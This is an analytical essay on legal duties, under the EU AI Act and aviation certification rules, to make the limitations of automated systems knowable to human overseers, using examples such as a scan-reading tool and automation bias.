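# Regulatory duties to make automated systems' limitations knowable to human overseers

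## What must an overseer know, and what can a rule require?

Laws on automated systems often rely on an overseer, a person whose task is to monitor the system for mistakes and to correct or stop it. Examples include a pilot monitoring an autopilot, a radiologist reviewing the results of a program that reads scans, and a case officer checking an algorithm's recommendation on a benefit claim. Overseers rarely build these systems and can seldom inspect their inner workings, so many of these laws also require the maker to tell overseers what the system cannot do.

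Duties of this kind appear in three bodies of rules. The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, requires providers (those who develop a system and place it on the market) to design high-risk systems so that humans can oversee them. Providers must also give deployers (those who use a system under their own authority) instructions that state the system's limits. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency approve the design of a large aeroplane only if its flight deck gives pilots the information they need for their tasks and helps them manage their own errors. US and EU medical-device law requires manufacturers to supply labelling (all written, printed or displayed information that accompanies a device) with the warnings and limits users need.

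The aviation and device rules have applied for years. The AI Act's high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### Why control is not enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains that philosophers usually set two conditions for holding a person morally responsible for an action. The control condition requires that the person acted with enough freedom or control, and the epistemic condition requires that she was sufficiently aware of what she was doing. In the entry's main example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. Nobody forced him to press the button. But if he thought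 it was a light switch, or did not know that Mary was there, it seems wrong to blame him unless his ignorance was his own fault. It might be his fault if, for example, he threw away the operating booklet that the fitness centre gave him when he started work.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of awareness the condition demands. Some require a conscious thought at the moment of acting. Others accept a dormant belief, because otherwise a babysitter who forgot an infant's allergy could excuse herself by saying it never crossed her mind. A further group drops the awareness requirement and asks whether the person should and could have known, given the evidence, the opportunity to process it and her mental capacities. A pilot who read a warning two years ago and is not thinking of it now fails the strictest test but may pass the dormant-belief test. On the last view, much depends on whether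 the cockpit gave her a fair chance to remember. The existence of a manual containing the warning does not settle whether she meets the condition on any of these views.

Oversight without knowledge does not work. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) derive four conditions for an overseer to be effective at reducing risk: causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access to the relevant aspects of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A stop button on a factory robot gives the person beside it causal power, but it protects nobody if that person cannot tell when to press it. The researchers also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an overseer who meets them can fairly be held to account, and needs only fitting intentions to be effective as well. Their proposal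 is conceptual, they did not test it on people, and they deliberately leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient" in a given setting. Still, it explains why a legislator who wants either effective oversight or fair accountability needs a duty about knowledge.

The two conditions also seem to affect each other in people's minds. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study built around a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This shows how overseers feel, which may differ from what they know. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an "illusion of human control", in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real means of doing so. Much the same illusion arises when an overseer has full authority but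 doesn't know when to use it.

### Power without know-how

Logicians who model responsibility distinguish having a way to prevent an outcome from knowing what that way is. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) give the example of drawing straws. Alice holds a long and a short straw so that only the tips show, and Bob picks one. Bob has the power to avoid the short straw, since one of his two possible choices would do so, but he doesn't know which. In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) give the example of a safe, where someone can know that some password opens it without knowing the password. In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018), Naumov holds people blameworthy for an outcome only if they had a way to prevent it, knew that they had one, and knew what it was.

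If two situations look the same to an overseer and call for different actions, she has the power to prevent harm but does not know how. Any rule she follows will produce the same action in both. Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, call such a rule a uniform strategy. Formally, a strategy ζ is uniform if ζ(q) = ζ(q′) whenever the agent cannot tell state q from state q′. They count a group as responsible for an outcome only if some uniform strategy would have let it avoid that outcome.

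Suppose a program marks two brain scans as clear, with the same score and no visible difference between them, but one patient has a haemorrhage. The radiologist is allowed to overrule the program on either scan. If she accepts both results, she misses the haemorrhage, and if she overrules both, she sends a healthy patient for treatment.

An overseer does not need to tell the two situations apart if one action is safe in both, because they can take that action every time. A radiologist with unlimited hours, for example, could re-read every scan. Knowing which situation applies becomes necessary when always taking the precaution would require too much work. It usually would, since organisations tend to buy automated tools to save that labour.

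Ignorance that ends in time to act does not remove responsibility either. Naumov and Tao imagine an agent who knows, before she becomes confused, that her confusion will end while she can still secure the right outcome. They conclude that she is responsible if she then fails to secure it. An overseer's responsibility therefore depends on what she knows, or could find out in time, when she has to decide.

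Often someone else has the missing know-how. In *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (2019), Naumov and Tao analyse the 1969 killing of Tatiana Tarasoff in California by Prosenjit Poddar, who had told a university psychiatrist that he meant to murder her. Her parents could have taken her away on holiday, but they did not know when the danger would come, while the university could estimate the time from the course of Poddar's depression. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist in this position must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may include a warning. Naumov and Tao describe the situation as a relation between two parties, one of whom knew how the other could have prevented the harm.

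The maker of an automated system is to the overseer roughly what the university was to the parents, because it has run the tests and seen where the system fails. But the university knew of one threat, to one person, at a roughly predictable time. A maker knows from testing that certain kinds of case go wrong more often, but it cannot know which of next year's patients will be affected, so it can give only a general warning.

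### What a manual can state in advance

A general limitation is a kind of case or condition in which a system tends to fail. For example, a tool may miss more haemorrhages on blurred scans, and a manual can include this. A failure in the case at hand is a specific error, such as the tool clearing a scan that shows a bleed. Because the manual was written before the scan was taken, the overseer has to detect this error from the display, the surroundings or an independent check.

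How much does knowing a tool's general limitation help an overseer catch its failure in a particular case? Suppose a tool clears 1,000 scans and misses 10 problems, 4 of them among 100 blurred scans and 6 among the other 900. The overseer has time to re-read 100 scans and finds every miss among those she re-reads.

| How the overseer chooses scans | Scans re-read | Misses caught, on average | Misses left |
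|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 1 | 9 |
| Aims for blurred scans but recognises only half of them, and fills the other 50 places with sharp scans at random | 100 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| All the blurred scans | 100 | 4 | 6 |
| Knows exactly where the tool has failed | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Re-reading 100 scans at random catches one miss on average, and in roughly a third of such batches it catches none. Re-reading 100 blurred scans catches four. This gain depends on two conditions. First, misses must be more common among blurred scans. Otherwise those 100 would contain only one miss on average, and a warning about blur would be useless. Second, the overseer must be able to observe the condition that the warning describes, which here means seeing which scans are blurred. If her screen shows only the tool's verdict, or shrinks the image until every scan looks sharp, she can know the limitation and still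 do no better than chance. A warning that a tool performs poorly in patients with an undiagnosed clotting disorder is unhelpful for the same reason, because the overseer can't tell who those patients are.

This changes what others can reasonably ask of her. On the strict definition, she is not responsible for the ten misses as a set, because she could not have prevented them all with 100 re-readings. Gladyshev and colleagues find this kind of result unsatisfactory. They imagine a medical adviser choosing among treatments after which the patient dies with a probability of 55, 30 or 10 per cent. No choice guarantees survival, but an adviser who picks either of the deadlier treatments has plainly done something wrong, so they propose a notion of responsibility for not choosing the safest option. By that standard, an overseer who can see the blur but still re-reads at random is responsible for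 leaving nine misses when she could have left six. The same criticism does not apply if she cannot see the blur, because every selection of 100 scans then looks equally good to her.

Even when an overseer can observe a limitation, she can't tell from it alone which outputs are wrong. The tool is right on 96 of the 100 blurred scans, so if she reversed its verdict on all of them, she would be wrong 96 times. She learns from the limitation which scans to check, but she has to re-read them independently to find the failures. She won't find the six misses on sharp scans, because the warning gives her no reason to open those files.

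For newer kinds of system, a manual may be able to cover even less. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks without step-by-step instructions, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all its possible action sequences and failures in advance. Testing long sequences also costs more than most deployers can afford, and checking the finished output does not reliably reveal errors. The paper proposes assessing the agent while it runs. Oversight would then depend less on what the overseer read beforehand and more on what she can detect at the time.

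Some failures can't be detected from a single case. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the radiologist who corrects one report from the people who monitor a tool over weeks for drift, a gradual decline in performance as conditions change. A radiologist may handle every scan sensibly and still be unable to notice that the tool has become slightly worse. The clinical safety officer who tracks results across many cases can notice it, but needs different information from the radiologist to do so.

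### Five things a rule can demand

A legislator who wants overseers to know a system's limits can ask for any of five things, each more demanding than the last:

1. The information exists. Somebody has measured how the tool performs on blurred scans. A maker that has counted only 10 misses in 1,000 has nothing to pass on about blur.
2. Somebody delivers it to the overseer. A hospital's purchasing office may hold the manual while the radiologists never see it, and Boeing did not explain a new flight-control function in the pilots' manual of the 737 MAX.
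3. It is understandable. A suitable reader could grasp it, which is doubtful for a table of sensitivity figures in an appendix if the reader is a case officer.
4. The overseer understands it. This particular person, with her training and workload, has read it and knows what it means for her cases.
5. She can use it at the moment of decision. The blur is visible, there is time to re-read, and she may overrule the tool.

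An inspector can use documents to check whether information about a system's limitations exists, whether it was delivered to the overseer and, to a degree, whether it is understandable. Documents can't establish whether the overseer actually understands the information or can use it, which also depends on the display and the time available. Regulators therefore have a practical reason to require only the first three, but the wording of a duty often leaves unclear whether it requires more. The AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that overseers "are enabled" to understand a system's limitations, which could mean that they can understand them or that they do.

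Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat the neighbouring duty, on awareness of over-reliance, as a mere requirement to notify. A provider could argue that it only has to make awareness possible. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that argument because the same article requires effective oversight, and judging whether a measure is effective means asking whether it produced the awareness.

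Meeting the earlier steps does not guarantee the later ones, and occasionally an overseer can do without one of them. An on-screen message that a scan is blurred and needs a second reading may lead a radiologist to the right action even if she never opened the manual. Gaube and colleagues divide the problem similarly, but from the overseer's side. They ask whether the relevant signs are available, whether the overseer detects them, interprets them correctly and is able to act, and whether an intervention is feasible in the circumstances. Their questions cover what happens at the screen in more detail than the five steps do. They give less attention to whether the maker produced the information, which a duty on makers governs most directly.

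The AI Act's list of what overseers must be able to understand covers the interpretation of a system's output but, as Sterz and colleagues point out, does not mention its input. In the scan example, blur is a property of the input. A provider could therefore explain every score the tool produces and still leave the overseer unable to see the blur, the one feature she needed to decide which scans to re-read. The broader duty to convey the system's limitations might fill this gap, but only if it is read as covering inputs.

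An overseer can also have all the information she needs on the screen and not look at it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, and the AI Act defines it in nearly those words. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition from psychology, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This definition is more informative here because it identifies the problem as a failure to look for evidence, where the overseer has stopped checking for signs of failure that are available to her.

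Reliable systems encourage inattention. The overseer in the example finds nothing wrong in 96 of the 100 blurred scans she re-reads, and each uneventful re-reading makes the next one seem less worth the effort. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers act rationally when they turn their attention elsewhere because a system works well, and that a long run without bad consequences can produce what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

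The AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, which treats the bias as one more thing for them to know. But Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, task complexity and accountability for outcomes among its likely causes. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer sets the workload, such as how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift.

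## What does the EU AI Act require?

The AI Act divides the duties about what overseers know between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider must supply instructions for use (Article 13) and design the system for human oversight (Article 14). The deployer must follow those instructions and choose suitable overseers (Article 26). These three articles cover only high-risk systems, but Article 4, on staff's general knowledge of AI, covers every AI system.

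### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act and needs a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body). It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

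Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on how its provider describes it. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the draft guidelines, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples and marketing promote them.

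Article 6(3) also exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, and the provider assesses the risk itself. One exemption covers a tool that checks a completed human assessment and is not meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a tool even when its maker intends it only as support. Once the provider claims the exemption, Article 14 and its clause on automation bias no longer apply, so the exemption assumes the careful human review that Article 14 was written to protect. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to address automation bias in the self-assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not add this requirement. Providers must still document the assessment and register the system in an EU database, though with less detail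 than before.

### Where each duty falls on the five steps

The five steps from the previous section are these: the information exists, it reaches the overseer, it is understandable, she understands it, and she can use it when she makes a decision.

| Duty | Who owes it | What it demands | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2) | Provider | Instructions that are clear and comprehensible to deployers | Understandable, but to the deployer |
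| Article 13(3) | Provider | A list of contents, including accuracy and limits | Information exists and reaches the deployer |
| Article 14(4)(a) to (c) | Provider | Overseers "are enabled" to understand limits, remain aware of automation bias and interpret outputs | Understandable to the overseer; whether she must actually understand is in dispute |
| Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | Provider | Overseers "are enabled" to override the output and stop the system | Part of use at the moment of decision: the power to act |
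| Article 26, on instructions | Deployer | Use that follows the instructions | Use at the moment of decision, if the instructions prescribe a check |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Actual understanding and use, in general terms |
| Article 4 | Both | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | An effort towards understanding, with no set result |

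### What the instructions must contain

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the maker of the scan-reading tool from the previous section would have to state:

- what the tool is for;
- the accuracy it reached in testing and the accuracy users can expect, with the metrics;
- "known and foreseeable" circumstances that may affect that accuracy;
- "known or foreseeable" circumstances of intended use or foreseeable misuse that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk;
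- where applicable, what the tool can do to explain its output, and how to interpret that output;
- "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people, and specifications for the input data;
- the human oversight measures;
- any changes planned in advance, the hardware and maintenance the tool needs and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs.

The accuracy clause refers to "known and foreseeable" circumstances, while the clause on risks refers to "known or foreseeable" ones. Read literally, the accuracy clause covers only circumstances that are both, so a provider that never tested blurred scans would not have to report how blur affects accuracy. The clause on risks also covers circumstances that were foreseeable but unknown. Because a missed haemorrhage endangers health, a provider that should have expected trouble with blur would have to report it under this clause,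 even if it did not know of the problem. The difference in wording may be only loose drafting.

Even under the wider wording, the instructions leave out failures that the provider has not found and could not reasonably have foreseen. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner that sharpens images in a way no one tested, and the tool starts to miss small bleeds. The instructions may have been complete when the provider wrote them, but the radiologist can't learn about this failure from them.

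The qualifier "when appropriate" matters because an overall accuracy figure can hide lower accuracy for a particular group. Suppose a tool is right in 99 per cent of all cases but only 90 per cent of cases from a group that makes up a twentieth of the patients. An overseer who knows only the overall figure would expect one error in every hundred cases from that group, when there are ten.

The provider may well have measured this. Laux and Ruschemeier quote the Act's rules on technical documentation, which include the "degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups". But that documentation is for authorities and the outside bodies that assess systems. A provider could therefore report the weak group's accuracy to its regulator but leave it out of the instructions, on the grounds that including it was not appropriate. A deployer who didn't know the figure existed would have difficulty challenging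 that choice.

Sterz and colleagues criticize Article 14 for listing the interpretation of outputs but not of inputs. The reference to input data partly addresses this criticism. For example, if the provider specifies a minimum sharpness for scans, the hospital learns that blur matters.

Throughout Article 13, the intended readers of the instructions for use are deployers, which in a hospital could mean a purchasing manager or an IT department. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" for them, but brevity and completeness conflict. A provider that knows of sixty conditions that affect accuracy can list them all and make the one that matters to the night shift hard to find, or list only ten and risk being accused of leaving something out. The article requires the information to be relevant but gives no rule for choosing what to include.

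The Act also requires a system design transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, so a good manual can't fully make up for an opaque product.

### What "are enabled" demands of the provider

The European Commission's text of Article 14 directs human oversight particularly at risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Overseers are therefore a last protection against failures the provider couldn't remove, which may well include those it understands least.

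The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the maker of the scan tool might program it to withhold its verdict on a blurred scan until the radiologist has opened the image, or might write in the instructions that radiologists should open blurred images themselves. Unlike the built-in measure, the instruction works only if the hospital makes sure that staff read it and follow it routinely, even on a busy night. The article requires only that the measures be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

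Paragraph 4 sets out what the provider must enable the overseer to do. Most of it concerns the system's general limitations and the overseer's powers, but point (a) also covers monitoring, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This is the closest the article comes to addressing failures in individual cases, and it is unclear whether it covers ordinary errors. If a tool misses 10 problems in 1,000 scans, and that is about the number given in its instructions, it is performing as expected. Any of those misses could kill a patient, but none is obviously an anomaly or a dysfunction.

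Point (d) is wider than point (a) because the overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation". If point (a) is read narrowly, she could reject any output but would get help recognising only the unusual failures, so she might not know when to use that power. If point (a) is read broadly, so that any wrong output counts as unexpected, she would get help with the other failures too, but providers would have to do much more.

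For one kind of system, remote biometric identification (such as matching faces in a crowd against a list), the article bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule applies even if no one suspects the match is wrong. National or EU law can set it aside as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can have very serious consequences.

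The rest of paragraph 4 uses the verb "are enabled". If a radiologist's software comes with a good one-hour course on its weaknesses and she skips it, she has arguably been enabled to understand them, even though she doesn't. The verb does rule out some compliance that exists only on paper, because information an overseer can't follow doesn't enable her to understand anything. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" weakens the duty further, since a provider can cite it to justify doing less where the stakes are low.

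### What deployers must add

Article 26 comes closer than Article 14 to requiring actual understanding. As quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier, it requires deployers to assign oversight to people who "have the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". A hospital that gives the task to an untrained person breaches this duty even if it offered training, because the person must have the competence and training the article lists.

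But it does not say what the competence must consist of. A radiologist with twenty years' experience is competent to read scans but may know nothing about how this tool behaves on blurred ones. "Necessary" most naturally means necessary for overseeing this system, which would include knowing its main limits. "Support" could likewise cover enough time to re-read doubtful scans, though the quoted wording does not set an amount.

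The duty to follow the instructions lets the provider influence the workplace. If the provider identifies re-reading blurred scans as an oversight measure, Article 13 requires the instructions to include it, and Article 26 then requires the hospital to do it. In principle the provider could also set a maximum number of scans per hour, but it has little commercial reason to, because every such condition makes the product more expensive to use, while a vague instruction to "exercise clinical judgement" adds no expense.

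### Must the provider inform, or succeed?

Lawyers disagree most about Article 14(4)(b), which requires that overseers be enabled to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, and argue that the requirement of effective oversight demands measures that work. They know of no other EU law that names a cognitive bias or requires anyone to make people aware of one, so courts have no close precedent. The drafting history helps little. An opinion of the European Parliament warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement and called for safety by design and appropriate training, but the Act's final recitals, which explain its purposes, no longer contain that explanation.

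The case for the narrower reading is stronger than the word "notify" suggests, and Laux and Ruschemeier make part of it themselves. The clause requires providers to enable awareness, but deployers control many of the conditions that decide whether an overseer stays alert. It would be odd to fine a software company because a hospital scheduled its staff for double shifts. The science is also unsettled. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that the weak wording may reflect uncertainty about what causes and reduces automation bias in work with AI, and a legislator might reasonably hesitate to require a remedy that nobody can specify.

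The article's wording also supports this reading. In the rule on biometric matches, where the drafters wanted a result, they wrote that the measures must "ensure" it, but they did not write that providers must ensure awareness.

Laux and Ruschemeier's argument from effectiveness still seems right as an objection to bare notices. A sentence on page 40 of a manual warning that users may over-rely on the system would satisfy a pure duty to notify but probably change nothing. But the word "effectively" supports their argument less firmly than they suggest, because Article 14(1) refers to systems that "can be effectively overseen", which again describes a possibility.

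A reading between these two fits the text better. Whether a design enables people to do something can be tested by giving it to ordinary overseers, under the conditions the instructions describe, and counting how many succeed. On this reading, the provider is responsible for a measure that fails with typical users, but not for an individual who ignored a measure that works for most. No court has chosen between the readings, because the duty does not yet apply.

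Laux and Ruschemeier draw ideas for how a provider could meet the stronger duty from efforts in US courts to reduce racial and gender bias. These include reminders of fallibility built into the work interface, a slower pace, simpler tasks, screens designed to avoid frustrating users, and records of past decisions that may reveal a pattern. They caution that these remedies may not carry over, because automation bias is mainly a matter of misplaced attention rather than social prejudice.

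A stronger duty could also lead providers to warn too much. A company afraid of fines could attach expressions of doubt to every output, until overseers reject correct results out of habit. Much of the harm would fall on the deployer and on the people whose claims or applications were wrongly decided. Research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate, suggests that this risk is real. The Act does not address such errors, which Laux and Ruschemeier suggest may reflect a choice to protect human autonomy and accept some mistakes.

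They also mention a more ambitious option, in which the provider anticipates how overseers will over- or under-correct the system and designs it to minimize the expected loss from errors. This would go beyond what point (b) requires and might conflict with point (c), on correct interpretation, because an overseer who doesn't know that the provider has already allowed for her likely reaction will misread the output.

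### Causes that the provider does not control

Point (b) binds the provider, but automation bias occurs at the deployer's workplace. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that Article 26(2)'s requirements on competence, training and support should be read together with Article 14. Deployers would then also have to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, as far as deployers control its causes. They could train staff, test candidates for susceptibility to the bias before appointing them, or make their teams more diverse. Laux and Ruschemeier call this interpretation possible and plausible, which is a fair assessment, since Article 26(2) does not mention the bias.

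The Act's duty to enable awareness does not obviously cover measures that change overseers' behavior without making them more aware. For example, halving a case officer's workload might make her much less likely to approve recommendations unread without teaching her anything about her tendency to do so. This may still do more good than a training video. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the Act unnecessarily narrows the range of remedies.

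### Proving that an overseer was unaware

A provider that breaches its duty can face a substantial fine, but someone would have to prove that overseers lacked awareness, which is a state of mind. Courts routinely infer mental states, for example when they decide whether a defendant acted intentionally. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that signs of automation bias could serve as evidence that the provider or deployer had failed to make overseers aware. However, a single bad decision is rarely enough to show automation bias.

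Suppose a radiologist misses 3 of every 100 bleeds when working alone, and 10 of every 100 when the tool has wrongly marked the scan as clear. The tool then accounts for about 7 of those 10 misses. No individual file shows whether she would have missed the bleed anyway, so a patient harmed by a miss can't show whether the tool caused it. Even estimating the tool's share requires someone to have measured both rates.

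Psychologists normally establish effects such as automation bias by experiment, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-creating an oversight process after the event would usually cost too much. A standard test for this bias might one day help, although they note that researchers still debate how well the Implicit Association Test, which measures unconscious associations, predicts behaviour. For now they see expert testimony as the only workable method. An expert could examine what the overseer was told and the time stamps of her decisions. A case officer who approved 200 recommendations in 20 minutes averaged six seconds on each and was probably not reading them.

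It can also be unclear whether a decision was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a recruitment tool that its provider considers fair if the selection rate for each minority group is at least 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the output fails the provider's test. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law, which relies less on statistics than on context, may support her judgement. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 100 per cent. If the overseer accepts the tool's list, it is hard to say whether she relied on it too much or exercised sound judgement about a small sample.

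Data protection law also limits automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the decision to grant a loan rested decisively on an automated score, even though a person had the formal power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a deployer could therefore meet its AI Act duties on awareness and competence and still make decisions that count as solely automated under data protection law.

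They mainly propose that technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with findings on all relevant biases. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the best method, but they doubt that legislators would require anything so costly for every high-risk system. A checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper. They chose standards because they thought the EU was unlikely to amend the Act. The EU did amend it the following year, but left the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26 unchanged.

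### What the 2026 amendments changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start. It postponed them by sixteen months, to December 2027, and postponed the duties for systems covered by Annex I product law by a year, to August 2028. The European Union said it did so because technical standards and other guidance were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities.

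Many existing systems will stay outside the duties for longer, because a system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only after a significant change to its design. According to the 2026 regulation, this exemption covers the type and model, not the individual copy. A bank could therefore keep buying new copies of an old credit-scoring model without receiving the instructions that Article 13 would require for a new model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. That deadline was already in the original Act, as the European Commission's draft guidelines show, although the law firm Cooley lists it among the new ones.

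The amendment to Article 4 most directly affects what overseers know. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure AI literacy among their staff. Under the new text, they must take measures to support its development but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Union justified the change on the grounds that the earlier duty burdened smaller companies and that one strict obligation did not suit all kinds of provider and deployer. According to Cooley, organisations will have less to prove in practice.

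The change has a limited effect on overseers. The sentence about guarantees refers to the obligation in Article 4 and does not mention Article 26(2), so deployers of high-risk systems must still choose overseers with the necessary competence. If both provisions apply to a case officer, her employer need not guarantee that she reaches any particular level of general AI literacy, but must not assign her to oversee a high-risk system unless she is competent to do it. Until the high-risk duties start, only the weaker obligation, in Article 4, applies to her employer.

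Another change concerns companies that build on somebody else's system. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if, for example, it puts its own name on one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a firm turns another company's document-summarising software into a tool for ranking job applicants. The firm must now write the instructions, but the original company may know far more about how the software fails. Article 25(2) already required the initial provider to cooperate, and now specifies that this includes, where relevant, informing the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" and giving it targeted technical access, including for testing.

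This duty helps at the start of the chain, because the new provider can't tell overseers about a limit it doesn't know of. But the provision omits the word "foreseeable", so the initial provider need only pass on the limits it has found. The duty also doesn't apply if the initial provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The software company can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms, and a firm that ignores that sentence would have to discover the failure modes itself.

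Article 25(4) requires component suppliers to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model. A provider that builds on exempt components therefore has no right under Article 25(4) to information about their weaknesses.

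The new Article 2(13) could matter more than any of these changes, depending on how the Commission uses it. It allows the Commission to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for high-risk systems under Annex I, where sectoral law gives an "equivalent or higher level of protection" of health, safety or fundamental rights. The limitation must not reduce the Act's overall protection. This range includes Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26, so deployers' duties would remain, though they might then depend on instructions written under another law.

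The test compares levels of protection, not what overseers know. A sectoral rule that requires a machine to shut itself down might protect people equally well, even if the operator learns less about when the machine fails. It is unclear whether the Commission would treat such a rule as equivalent to Article 13. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and requirements concerned. Medical devices are among the products that could be affected. Aviation was already outside most of the Act's direct requirements, and the 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group.

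### Guidance so far

In an undated notice, the European Commission said it planned to develop guidance during 2026 on several matters, including the high-risk requirements. The 2026 draft guidelines cover only classification. According to the draft, further guidelines will cover the requirements themselves and the obligations of providers and deployers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gave 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation on the draft.

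Guidelines on human oversight do not appear to have come out by late November 2026. That month, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was seeking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must complete before they start using an Annex III system. Only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. The amended Act's recitals also call for guidelines by 1 August 2027 to help companies covered by Annex I combine the Act with their sectoral rules. For now, providers have to rely on the wording of Article 14 and the arguments of commentators to judge whether a warning about automation bias is enough.

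## What do aviation certification rules require?

An airline may not carry passengers in a new model of airliner until an aviation authority has approved its design. To get this approval, the manufacturer must show that the design meets every applicable requirement. For large aeroplanes, the US requirements are in part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a closely matching set, CS-25, in which most sections have the same number as their US counterparts.

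Section 25.1302 deals most directly with what pilots know. It requires an applicant to show that trained pilots can do their work safely with the equipment, and a warning in a manual would rarely be enough. Under the AI Act, by contrast, lawyers can still argue about whether a provider has to do more than notify overseers of a problem.

### How design came to count as a cause of pilot error

The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), which introduced section 25.1302 in the US, cites analyses of accidents involving large aeroplanes that found crew performance and error were significant factors in most of them. Regulators had dealt with such errors mainly through training, licensing and operating procedures, and through design rules on specific matters such as where controls go. In June 2004, a human factors working group reported to the FAA that flight deck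 design can itself contribute to errors. It recommended explicit requirements to help pilots avoid and manage errors. EASA adopted these requirements in 2006, and the FAA did so in 2013.

None of the six companies and associations that commented on the US proposal opposed it, but some doubted that it would work as intended. The aircraft maker Cessna called the criteria "highly subjective" and expected different FAA offices to reach different conclusions. The FAA replied that having no criteria causes more disagreement. It also expected no extra cost, because manufacturers already complied with the European rule or intended to. Garmin, which makes flight-deck electronics, disagreed, writing that very few applicants had "truly complied" with that rule and that most projects since 2006 had modified existing aircraft, which often don't have to meet the latest requirements. If Garmin was right,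 the European rule had changed relatively few flight decks in its first seven years.

### What section 25.1302 demands

The current eCFR rule, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, covers installed equipment that pilots use from their normal seats. The applicant must show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely perform all the tasks its intended functions involve, both with each system alone and with the systems in combination. Two displays that are clear separately can therefore still fail the requirement if they contradict each other.

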